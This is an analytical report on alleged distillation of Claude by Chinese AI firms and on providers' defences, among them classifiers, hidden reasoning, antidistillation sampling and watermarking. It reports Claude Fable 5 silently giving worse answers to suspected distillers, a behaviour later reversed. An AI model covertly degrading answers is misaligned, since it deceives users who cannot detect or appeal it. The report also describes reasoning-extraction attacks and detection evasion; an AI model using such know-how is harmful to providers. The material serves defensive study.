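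| Campaign, by Anthropic's count | Exchanges | Tokens (billions) | Training operations (× 10²¹) | Share of V3's pretraining | Cost at API prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.3–3 | 0.07–0.7 | 0.002–0.02% | $4,500–$45,000 |
| Moonshot, reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | 6.8–68 | 1.5–15 | 0.05–0.5% | $0.1–1.0 million |
| MiniMax, reported February 2026 | 13 million | 26–260 | 5.8–58 | 0.2–1.8% | $0.4–3.9 million |
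| All three, reported February 2026 | 16 million | 32–320 | 7.1–71 | 0.2–2.2% | $0.5–4.8 million |
| Z.AI, June–July 2026 | 3.4 million | 6.8–68 | 1.5–15 | 0.05–0.5% | $0.1–1.0 million |
| DeepSeek, July 2026 | 12.1 million | 24–242 | 5.4–54 | 0.2–1.6% | $0.4–3.6 million |
| Moonshot, May–July 2026 | 23 million | 46–460 | 10–102 | 0.3–3.1% | $0.7–6.9 million |
| Alibaba, May–July 2026 | 151 million | 302–3,020 | 67–670 | 2–20% | $4.5–45 million |

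The cost estimates are rough. Opus models are more expensive than Sonnet, but input tokens are cheaper than output tokens, and resellers can charge far less than the list price.

The higher token figures probably overstate the amount of training data, because they count the same text many times. In the MiniMax example of an agent fixing a shipping bug, each request repeats the earlier ones, so the six exchanges add up to 20,260 tokens of input and output. The finished recording has only 4,570, of which the teacher wrote 360. At the same ratios, Alibaba's 3 trillion tokens would yield about 680 billion tokens of recordings, including 54 billion written by Claude. Claude's real share was probably larger, because Alibaba allegedly had it write out its reasoning in every reply.

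These estimates make the agencies' total of "billions of tokens" look low. Anthropic's counts for five of the six firms add up to more than 205 million exchanges, or about 410 billion tokens at 2,000 tokens per exchange. For the total to be under 10 billion, the average exchange would have to be shorter than 50 tokens, or two or three sentences. The agencies may be using "billions" loosely, or they may have left out most of the exchanges from the summer of 2026. Their entry on Alibaba covers only late 2025, which suggests the second explanation.

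### Why token counts are a poor guide

A small amount of distilled data can greatly improve a model. The set DeepSeek used to distil R1 greatly improved the Qwen and Llama students, though it had only 4.3 billion tokens, 0.03% as many as V3's pretraining data. Unlike most pretraining text, a distilled set can consist entirely of step-by-step solutions to hard problems.

Distilled data can also make reinforcement learning much more productive. Suppose a student model solves a type of task once in 1,000 attempts. If it makes 16 attempts at each task, it will solve only about 1.6% of the tasks at least once, and it will learn nothing from the rest because all its attempts get the same score. If a few thousand copied examples raise its success rate to one attempt in ten, it will solve about 81% of the tasks at least once. The same amount of computing then produces about 50 times as many tasks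 the student can learn from. Most of the later improvement would come from the student's own attempts, but it might never have started without the copied examples.

A small training budget doesn't rule out a large effect from distillation. DeepSeek reported using 5,000 GPU hours for all of V3's post-training. At the speed of V3's pretraining, that is enough to train on about 28 billion tokens, more than six times the number in the R1 distillation set.

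Even a huge number of exchanges may have little effect. Some may have been for serving customers, benchmarking, research or data cleaning rather than for producing new training examples. Most of Alibaba's came too late for the Qwen models that Anthropic names. Extra examples also improve a model less and less, as the *s1* experiment showed.

More data can even do harm. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers. A firm has to do its own research to find out which answers help and how to mix them with other data.

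### What the accusers and the sceptics claim

Anthropic says distillation gives a firm advanced abilities for a fraction of the time, computing and cost of developing them independently. It also argues that the gains can spread to subjects the exchanges never covered, because nearly every task depends on general reasoning.

Some supporters of the accusations make a weaker claim than the agencies. A Just Security article that argues for sanctions quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who calls distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. The article also acknowledges that the improvement from any given campaign is hard to measure from outside.

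Lambert, writing in February 2026 in response to Anthropic's first accusations, called the benefits of distillation "very jagged". A firm that has not yet built its own training process for a skill can improve quickly by distilling the model that is best at it. Claude was a good model to distill for agent work early in 2026 because no other model quite matched it, but Lambert expected that advantage to fade within months. For mathematics, firms could already choose among many good models to distill.

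Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges had at most a negligible effect on its next model, and suspects that a small team made them without much of the company knowing. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he guesses that each response had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, or 150 to 400 billion in all. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert considers a set ten times as large quite reasonable, so the two firms could have used this much data to improve their models meaningfully. His guess about response length may be too high, since a coding agent's replies are often only a few hundred tokens each.

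Even so, Lambert does not consider distillation a crucial factor in what the firms achieved after pretraining. The best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, and most of the computing for it goes into generating the student's own attempts, which another model's answers cannot replace. This is a good argument against the idea that the firms reached the frontier by copying alone. But the two methods are not fully separate, because distilled examples can determine whether reinforcement learning works at all.

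He went further after Moonshot released Kimi K3, writing in *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* (2026) that distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". He based this partly on Moonshot's published research on model design. For each token, K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", which are specialised parts of the network. It also uses Kimi Delta Attention, a method for handling long texts that Moonshot introduced in an earlier paper. The method is similar to one that academics published in late 2024, and Alibaba's latest models use a related design.

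However, a good design does not show where the training data came from, and K3 could also have benefited from distillation. Lambert had no access to the training data, so his estimate of a "relatively small degree" is an expert's judgement based on the finished model.

Published training recipes leave the same question open. Lambert's summary of the recipe for Z.AI's GLM-5 lists supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent work and general tasks, but omits who or what wrote the answers for the first stage. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes distillation as widespread in the later training of leading models, and the teacher is often the developer's own model.

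Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*, discuss several other reasons for the firms' progress after visiting Chinese laboratories:

- **More chips.** They think the firms have far more computing power than when they trained their previous models, partly through smuggling and through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Brand also says that the LongCat team very likely trained its latest model entirely on Chinese chips.
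- **Fewer customers.** The firms serve fewer people than OpenAI or Anthropic, so they can use more of their chips for training.
- **Focus.** The teams they met had two or three hundred researchers who concentrated on making one model very good. A Kimi engineer told Lambert that it helped to be catching up instead of trying to push the frontier.
- **Bought data.** In April, the laboratories seemed to use surprisingly little data from outside suppliers. By July, Lambert was hearing about new Chinese companies that sold it, though Brand was not sure how far to trust what the laboratories had told them.

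Lambert and Brand do not estimate how much each of these contributed. Any of them could have improved the models alongside distillation, so progress that seems surprising is hard to attribute to distillation.

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, takes a different view from the agencies and Lambert. He argued in his April memorandum that distilled models do not match the originals overall but, as Axios reports, claimed that they "appear to match" American models at a fraction of the cost. If he is right, distillation explains more of the firms' benchmark scores than of their models' real ability, and the models should do worse on tests their developers have not seen.

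### How the released models perform

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has tested several of the firms' models. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones, as NIST reported. That November, CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but still behind the leading American models.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It used a statistical method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark task's difficulty. An extra 400 points on the ability scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

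CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks, some of which were not public, before it saw the results.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar difference. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well behind the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. The table gives CAISI's scores on three public tests and PortBench.

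| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics, public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair, public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

These results fit Kratsios's view, but they have other explanations. All four models get nearly everything right in mathematics, so that test could not reveal a large difference between them. The Chinese models also trail on the public software-repair test, though by less than on PortBench. A developer can also raise its public scores without a teacher model, by using reinforcement learning on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. Lambert says that Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks differently and that this makes them look somewhat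 closer to the frontier than they are.

Some see signs of distillation in Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether K3 could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the leading American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

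The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 lags in hacking. Claude's safeguards block many hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few good examples. However, Z.AI also allegedly distilled Claude, and CAISI found its GLM-5.2 closer to the American frontier in hacking than overall, so weak hacking skills are not a reliable sign of distillation. Moonshot may have spent less effort on hacking.

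The size of the gap over time is not clear evidence either. Just Security says Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The agencies date the first campaigns to late 2024, and CAISI still measured an eight-month gap in April 2026. One might expect a smaller gap if distillation had become the core of the firms' work during that time, but American companies were spending heavily on computing, so the gap might have grown without distillation.

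By the summer of 2026, several measures did suggest that the firms were catching up:

- GLM-5.2 came out about six months after the American model that CAISI considered its equal.
- Lambert put the gap at perhaps three to five months after K3's release.
- Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Chinese models performed 6% below American ones in June, down from 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
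- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, put the gap at about 3% in October.

The percentages cannot be converted into months, and such gaps can shrink just because the best models approach a test's maximum score. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena's text leaderboard. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted only 12 wins for K3 over Claude Fable 5 on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. Brand complains that each side picks the benchmarks that support its view.

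### Recognising a teacher from its student's answers

If outsiders could trace a released model to its teacher, they would not have to rely on the providers' records. The simplest method is to ask the model what it is. Soon after DeepSeek-V3's release in December 2024, its replies sometimes identified it as ChatGPT, so its training data probably included text in which an assistant calls itself ChatGPT. That text could have come from ordinary web pages, which is where DeepSeek says the OpenAI answers in V3's pretraining data came from.

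The name a model gives for itself is also easy to change. Fine-tuning on a few examples can teach it to give the right name, and a developer that wanted to hide which model it had distilled could delete every mention of that model from the training data. A model that names itself correctly may therefore still have learned a great deal from Claude.

Another method compares writing style. Researchers can train a classifier on answers from several known models, then see which of them a new model's answers most resemble. A match is weaker evidence of distillation if models that were not distilled from the suspected teacher often match it too.

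Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a firm distilled Claude, then finds that the firm's model uses a phrase that appears in 90% of models distilled from Claude. If only 5% of other models use the phrase, the odds become 90 to 5, and the probability rises to about 95%. If 60% of other models use it because they were trained on so many AI-written web pages, the odds are 90 to 60, and the probability rises only to 60%. As more AI text appears online, more of these phrases will spread to models whose developers never queried Claude.

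Shared mistakes can be stronger evidence. If two models give the same false birthplace for an obscure mathematician, coincidence is unlikely, because they could have named thousands of other places. But if someone published the first model's answer, the second might have learned it from the web.

Claude Fable 5 came out only weeks before Kimi K3, too late for many of its answers to reach K3 through ordinary web pages. Researchers could therefore look for unusual mistakes that both models make but earlier Claude and Kimi models do not. Several such mistakes would support the agencies' claim about Fable 5 much better than a general resemblance to Claude would.

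Even a convincing match might not mean that the firm queried Claude directly. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its model Inkling. If K2.5 was trained on Claude's answers, Inkling might have acquired some of Claude's traits through it. Lambert calls the general problem "teacher ambiguity" in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. Strong open models now work well as teachers, so a developer can distil plenty of data without using Claude or GPT.

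None of these methods measures how much a student model gained. The 2023 imitation study found that a model could copy ChatGPT's style closely while learning almost none of its knowledge. Conversely, a firm that had Claude write practice tasks or grade answers might improve its model a lot without making it sound much like Claude.

### What distillation means for chip controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to preserve its lead in computing power. According to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China had 14%.

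Just Security argues that distillation undermines this policy. American companies use their chips to train a strong model, and a Chinese firm can then obtain some of the results as text without importing any chips. Just Security therefore recommends that the government act against distillation as well as chip smuggling.

The estimates above support part of this argument. At V3's pretraining speed, a model of that size could train on Alibaba's 302 billion tokens in about 54,000 GPU hours, 2% of the GPU hours used to pretrain V3. Chip controls can do little to stop a firm from training on answers it has already collected. This weakens Anthropic's February argument that restricting chips also limits how much firms can distil.

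Lambert thinks restricting chips would do far more than restricting distillation. A firm that distills still needs chips for pretraining and for the student model's own attempts in reinforcement learning. Chips are also easier to control than access to an online service because they are physical goods. He doubts providers can completely prevent distillation while they sell access through APIs.

He also sees distillation partly as a response to the chip shortage. Some Chinese firms have more money than they can spend on chips, so paying for another company's answers is one of their few ways to get the benefit of more computing. On this view, the campaigns are evidence that the controls are working. The alleged smuggling also supports this view. A senior US official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips, according to Just Security. Firms would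 have much less reason to take that risk if distillation were an adequate substitute for chips.

The strongest American claims are hard to reconcile. The agencies call distillation the core of the firms' development. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, has testified that access to advanced chips is "the central bottleneck" preventing China from overtaking the United States. But training on distilled answers needs few chips. The more of the firms' progress distillation explains, the less a chip shortage should hold them back, at least until their models match the ones they distill from.

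Both claims could be partly true if distillation reduces the need for chips at some stages of training and makes them more useful at others. Training a model on copied solutions can spare a firm much of the reinforcement learning needed to teach a skill from scratch. But once the model can solve some of the tasks, each extra GPU hour of reinforcement learning improves it more, so a firm that distils successfully may want more chips than before.

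### A comparison that would isolate the effect

The clearest test would begin with three copies of one pretrained model. A developer would fine-tune the first on Claude's answers to a set of prompts and the second on answers to the same prompts from the best open model or the developer's own model. The third would not be trained on another model's answers. The developer would then train all three with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, keep the total computing budget the same for each, and compare them on private tests of coding, agent work and reasoning.

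Suppose the copy trained on Claude's outputs scored 60%, the copy trained on an open model's outputs scored 57%, and the copy trained without distillation scored 50%. Distillation would have added ten points, but using Claude instead of the open model would have added only three. The three-point difference is the relevant one because the agencies' claim is about American models. The developer could also keep training the other two copies until they matched the first and report how many extra GPU hours they needed, which would be a more useful measure for chip policy.

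The Chinese firms could run this test with the data they used, but they would have to admit to having it. Anthropic could run a version with an open Qwen model as the student. It says its own distillation experiments produced significant improvements, and it could start by publishing those scores alongside the scores of a student trained on a different teacher's answers. The results would show how much Claude's answers can improve such a model, but not what the accused firms did with them.

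The American companies' efforts to stop distillation might also provide a rough test. If the accused firms began to fall behind in coding and agent work after losing access, but kept pace in other subjects, that would suggest they had depended on answers from American models. The evidence would be stronger if Chinese firms that had not been distilling kept improving at the same rate.

If Chinese models fall behind, the size of the gap alone will not show whether the crackdown on distillation or tighter US chip controls caused it, because the two have come at about the same time. A reading list by Lambert and Brand includes posts on defences against distillation, published by Anthropic in October 2026 and OpenAI in November, and a November article from the newsletter ChinaTalk that predicts a new US rule on remote access to chips will slow China's AI. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat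 as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warns that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, and cites both export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

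## How providers detect distillation and make it less useful

A provider can detect the accounts that distil its model, or make the text they collect less useful for training. Detecting them is difficult because individual requests look ordinary. Any business might send the data analyst prompt that Anthropic published, which became suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived.

Repeated prompts alone are weak evidence of distillation. A shop that runs a customer-service assistant on Claude sends the same instructions with every question, perhaps a million times a month. But it uses an account in its own name, and the questions cover whatever its customers want to know. A distillation project is more likely to spread near-identical prompts across accounts presented as unrelated, and to work through one skill systematically. SecureWorld reports that the agencies describe volumes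 from thousands to millions of queries on a single topic.

Providers can also look at how heavily an account is used. According to the military communications association AFCEA, the agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, traffic on the scale of a large business, and subscriptions with too much use for their price. People stop to read, eat and sleep, so a subscription that runs at its limit all week is probably automated or shared.

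All of these signals have innocent explanations. A start-up may test its product at full speed on its first day, a company may pay for fifty employees with one card, and a university may send thousands of maths problems to compare models. Distillers can also keep each account's use low. The network that allegedly carried requests from Moonshot's customers averaged fewer than six requests a day per account. Anthropic says another proxy network mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

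Providers therefore try to judge accounts in groups. Anthropic says it tries to trace a suspicious network to an organisation so that it can act against the whole network at once. It can also require users to verify their identity and bans those who fail.

### False alarms

A classifier is a program that, in this case, sorts customers into suspicious and ordinary. Even a very accurate one can flag mostly innocent people if distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has a million customers, and its classifier catches 90% of distillers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would wrongly flag about 1,000 customers, so if there were fewer than about 1,100 distillers, most of the flagged customers would be innocent.

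| Distillers among the million | Distillers flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 10% |

A flag is stronger evidence when there are more distillers, because the number of innocent customers flagged hardly changes. Adding a second check that only 1% of innocent customers fail could cut a thousand false alarms to about ten, but the reduction would be smaller if innocent customers, such as a university comparing models, tend to fail both checks for the same reason.

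Anthropic gives a similar error rate for a classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. It wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. This rate is per request, and one customer may send thousands. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and errors were independent, a coding agent would have a 4.9% chance of at least one wrongful block over 50 harmless requests and a 63% chance over 1,000. In practice the errors probably cluster, so most customers would never see one, while a researcher who studies how models reason might see many.

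Customers can also be charged for requests that are blocked by mistake. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has again charged for requests blocked by safeguards with an error rate below 0.1%, which makes trial and error more expensive for distillers. It also gives tighter usage limits to accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning.

### Hiding the reasoning

Hiding the reasoning trace protects the most useful part of an exchange without the provider having to identify who is distilling. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, begun by the first week of July 2026, to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models.

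In October, Anthropic released results from an experiment that tested how much providers protect their models by showing only a summary of the reasoning trace. According to 许, a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%.

The share of the training gain that summaries removed depends on the student's score before training, which the paper doesn't report. If that score was 70%, summaries removed more than four fifths of the gain. If it was 40%, they removed only about a fifth, and summarised traces would still be very good training data.

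According to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, OpenAI also found that student models did better when trained on exact traces than on high-level summaries. It trained them on coding and defensive security work, using supervised fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning.

O’Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to check what an agent is doing. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete old backups. The summary might read "identified unused files and removed them", while the full trace shows that the agent wasn't sure about one file and guessed. A customer who saw the guess in time could stop the deletion. O’Shei acknowledges that written reasoning isn't completely reliable, but thinks it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

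Customers can still inspect the agent's commands and their results, and can require approval before it deletes anything. The provider can also monitor the full reasoning, but the customer has to trust the provider to notice problems, and the provider knows much less about which of the customer's files matter.

### Anthropic's preserved thinking

A customer's software normally sends back the conversation so far with each request. It can't send back reasoning that the provider has withheld, but the model may need that reasoning to continue a task. Anthropic therefore gives customers the reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which their software can store and return but not read.

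In 2026 Anthropic's API began checking whether those blocks come back with the same standing instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced them, according to the company's *Preserved thinking*. If these have changed, the API returns an error. A developer can instead choose to have the affected blocks removed, and Claude then answers without that part of its earlier reasoning.

The rule covers every API account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic says it started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation from them. This spares established customers some disruption, but leaves those models less protected against distillers with older accounts.

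Many developers had good reasons to change earlier messages. When a coding agent's conversation gets very long, for example, the developer's software may replace the first 150 steps with a one-page summary. Under the new rule, later thinking blocks then no longer match what comes before them. If the developer drops those blocks, Claude may have to work out again why it rejected a particular fix, which Anthropic warns can use significantly more output tokens. Anthropic offers its own tools for summarising conversations and changing an agent's tools without breaking the match.

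On some models, a thinking block works only for the account that created it or a linked account. This makes it harder for a banned distiller to continue saved conversations. It also protects honest customers, because a leaked conversation might otherwise expose private information in the hidden reasoning.

### Altering answers without telling the user

The agencies also recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to requests that are very likely to be malicious distillation, according to Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*. This is meant to weaken what the student model learns, and it depends on keeping the change secret from the user.

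The argument for keeping countermeasures secret is that the firms allegedly adapt to the ones they detect. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe systems that automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one, and quality checks meant to detect countermeasures. An error message would trigger a switch. A plausible but less useful answer might go into the training set, and the firm would then waste computing power as well as money.

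Adding random mistakes probably wouldn't hurt distillation much, since a firm can filter out many of them and the *s1* student performed well despite wrong answers in its training data. A provider needs changes that survive filtering and still push the student in the wrong direction.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find them. At each step, a teacher usually has several reasonable tokens to choose from. The method favours those that would do the most harm to a student trained on them. If q(k) is the teacher's ordinary probability for token k, the altered teacher chooses tokens in proportion to

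q(k) × exp(λ h(k)).

Here h(k) estimates how much training on k would worsen a student's performance on some test task, and λ sets the strength of the alteration. The provider can't examine the real student, so it uses a stand-in model. It makes two copies of the stand-in, shifts the weights of one slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the task, and shifts the other the opposite way. Then

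h(k) ≈ [log p₊(k) − log p₋(k)] / 2ε,

where p₊ comes from the worsened copy, p₋ from the improved one, and ε is the size of the shift. If the worsened copy finds a token more likely than the improved copy does, training a student to write that token will tend to move it towards the worsened copy.

Suppose the teacher is in the middle of a solution and three words could come next. The values of h are invented.

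| Next word | h | Ordinary probability | Probability with λ = 0.5 | Probability with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | −1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| then | +1 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| but | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

A reader would hardly notice the weaker setting, because the teacher model often wrote "then" anyway. The stronger setting makes the teacher almost stop writing "so", even where "so" would have led to a better solution.

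Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems. Students trained on the altered traces did much worse than those trained on ordinary traces, and the teacher lost less accuracy than the students did. But the teacher lost more accuracy as the alteration got stronger, so an honest user who received altered answers would also get worse ones. The method also requires extra computation for every token, because the provider has to run both copies of the stand-in. Success with a small student does not show that the method would work against a firm that mixes data from several teachers and follows fine-tuning with large-scale reinforcement learning.

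Secretly altering answers is worse for a wrongly suspected customer than a block, because customers who don't know about the alteration can't appeal. In the example with a million customers, about a thousand innocent ones would receive weakened answers. A programmer might spend days looking for a fault in the wrong place, and a researcher might publish a comparison that makes the model look worse than it is. Limiting the alterations to high-confidence cases reduces the number of customers wrongly affected, but the public can't check how many there are.

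Anthropic tried secretly altering answers before the agencies recommended it, but stopped within days of launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. AI Brief's *Anthropic reverses Claude Fable's invisible anti-distillation guardrail* (2026) reports that Fable 5 had silently given worse answers to suspected distillation requests. Researchers and competitors objected that this could corrupt evaluations and legitimate development work. Anthropic apologised and said it would visibly pass such requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

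Anthropic warned that visible safeguards may be easier to work around and may produce more false alarms while it adjusts its classifiers, according to WinBuzzer (2026). A distiller who can see when a request triggers the classifier can look for similar requests that don't. The provider may then have to flag a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. Innocent customers would be interrupted more often but would at least know which model had answered.

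A watermark does less harm to honest users because it is meant to leave a trace in the student rather than make it worse. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible tokens into two halves at each position, and the teacher slightly favours one half. Ordinary text contains about 50% favoured tokens. If a suspected student produced 52% over 10,000 tokens, the excess would be four times the typical random variation. An excess at least that large would occur by chance in about one in 30,000 tests.

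*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander and colleagues, 2024) showed that traces of a watermark can survive training. They were detectable, with less than a 1 in 100,000 probability of a chance result, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Such a test could help providers distinguish distillation from the phrases that models pick up from each other through web pages. If a provider used a separate key to watermark its replies to one suspicious network, finding that key's pattern in a Chinese model would suggest that replies sent to that network had reached the training data. It would not show who had sent the requests, since the model's developer might have bought the text from a reseller.

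### The October and November figures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, says early evidence suggests the company's new methods have reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the number of reasoning tokens extracted is 10 to 100 times lower. These figures describe the same result, since a tenfold reduction is 90% and a hundredfold reduction is 99%.

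Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Suppose distillers extract 100 million tokens a day and Anthropic detects 80% of them. New defences then cut the true amount to 20 million, but the remaining distillers are better at hiding, and Anthropic detects only 40%. Its count falls by 90%, from 80 million to 8 million, although the true reduction is 80%. The actual gap between the measured and true reductions could be larger or smaller than in this example.

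The reduction also applies only to reasoning, so it doesn't show how many ordinary answers, grades or practice tasks distillers still collect. It doesn't cover conversations that firms buy from resellers without contacting Claude. Less data need not make a student model proportionally worse. If every one of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges had supplied a reasoning trace, a 99% cut would leave 1.5 million, nearly twice as many examples as DeepSeek used to distil R1. A better measure would be how much a student improves when trained on what distillers can still obtain.

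OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. OpenAI reports its progress by how often attacks succeed in its own tests. The success rate of attacks aimed at extracting reasoning from earlier requests fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. For reasoning about the current request, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026).

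If each attempt costs five cents, a trace costs about nine cents at a 54% success rate and $25 at 0.2%. At the lower rate, bulk collection would be very expensive if every attempt had the same chance of success, but a distiller can test many methods and then use only those that work. Anthropic describes a Chinese laboratory that tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the laboratory used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. A low average success rate is therefore reassuring only if the provider can quickly stop the few methods that still work.

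Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack, 许 reports. It also says it has given up "meaningful" revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. The lost revenue is plausible because distillers pay for the answers they collect. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). That figure includes other kinds of rule-breaking, so distillers' share was presumably smaller. A provider that doesn't block distillers keeps their revenue, but may later lose customers to a cheaper competitor trained on its answers.

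### Sharing information between providers

Distillers may respond to one company's defences by moving to another company's models, as Moonshot's reported turn to Google's and Meta's models suggests. Anthropic says that when Z.AI's staff gave up on Fable, they chose their next targets because they considered the safeguards weaker. If extraction from Claude falls, distillation from American companies' models overall may therefore fall by less.

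By sharing information, providers can also detect campaigns that none of them would notice alone. Suppose a reseller uses each payment card for two accounts at each of three AI companies. Each company sees only two accounts on a card, which could belong to a family or small business. Together, the companies would see six accounts on the card, all switching between the same models at the same times, which is much more suspicious. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the Chinese firms spread their requests over several providers to avoid detection by any one of them.

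The agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators (which sell access to many companies' models) to compare such activity, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. Anthropic said in February that it was already sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. It also said industry partners had seen some of the same actors on their platforms, and that this helped it trace campaigns to particular firms.

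Providers can share fairly limited indicators, such as network addresses or coded versions of payment details, without sharing customers' conversations. But if one provider wrongly flags a university laboratory and two others ban it because of that warning, the laboratory loses access to three companies' models. The three bans may also look like independent confirmation, even though they all rest on one error. Each company should check a warning against its own records before acting on it, and tell the others when it withdraws an accusation.

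Even good records may not show whether the customer had permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, calls for shared norms but says it is particularly hard to discourage abuse without discouraging legitimate uses, including authorised distillation. A company with a licence to distil a model may send the same repetitive, narrowly focused requests as one without, so a cloud platform that sees only the traffic would have to ask the model's owner whether the customer has a licence.

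## Whether the alleged conduct is unlawful, and how governments have responded

No US law specifically bans distillation, so prosecutors and AI companies would have to use older laws on contracts, copyright, trade secrets, computer misuse and fraud. Most of these depend more on how a firm got a model's answers, including whether it had permission, than on what it did with them.

Training on another model's answers is lawful if the owner allows it, as OpenAI does with its openly licensed GPT-oss-20b. The table shows how the law might apply to the other alleged acts. The table also includes stolen cards and passwords, which the NSA, CISA and FBI do not mention in their summary.

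| Act | Main laws | How strong the claim looks |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model on the answers | Copyright | Weak, because the answers may have no copyright |
| Breaking a ban on training competing models | Contract | Strong if the firm accepted the terms, but hard to enforce in China |
| Extracting hidden reasoning | Trade secrets, computer misuse | Plausible but untested |
| Opening accounts under false identities | Fraud, computer misuse | Fairly strong against whoever lied, weaker against a reseller's customer |
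| Returning under new names after a ban | Computer misuse | Strong if the firm knew about the ban |
| Using stolen cards or passwords | Fraud, computer misuse | Very strong if evidence connects the firm to the theft |

### Contracts

Breach of contract is the simplest claim. A customer accepts the provider's terms when opening an account and breaks them by training a competing model on the replies. But the provider has to show that the Chinese firm was the customer. If a reseller opened the account or sold the firm saved conversations, the firm may never have agreed to the terms.

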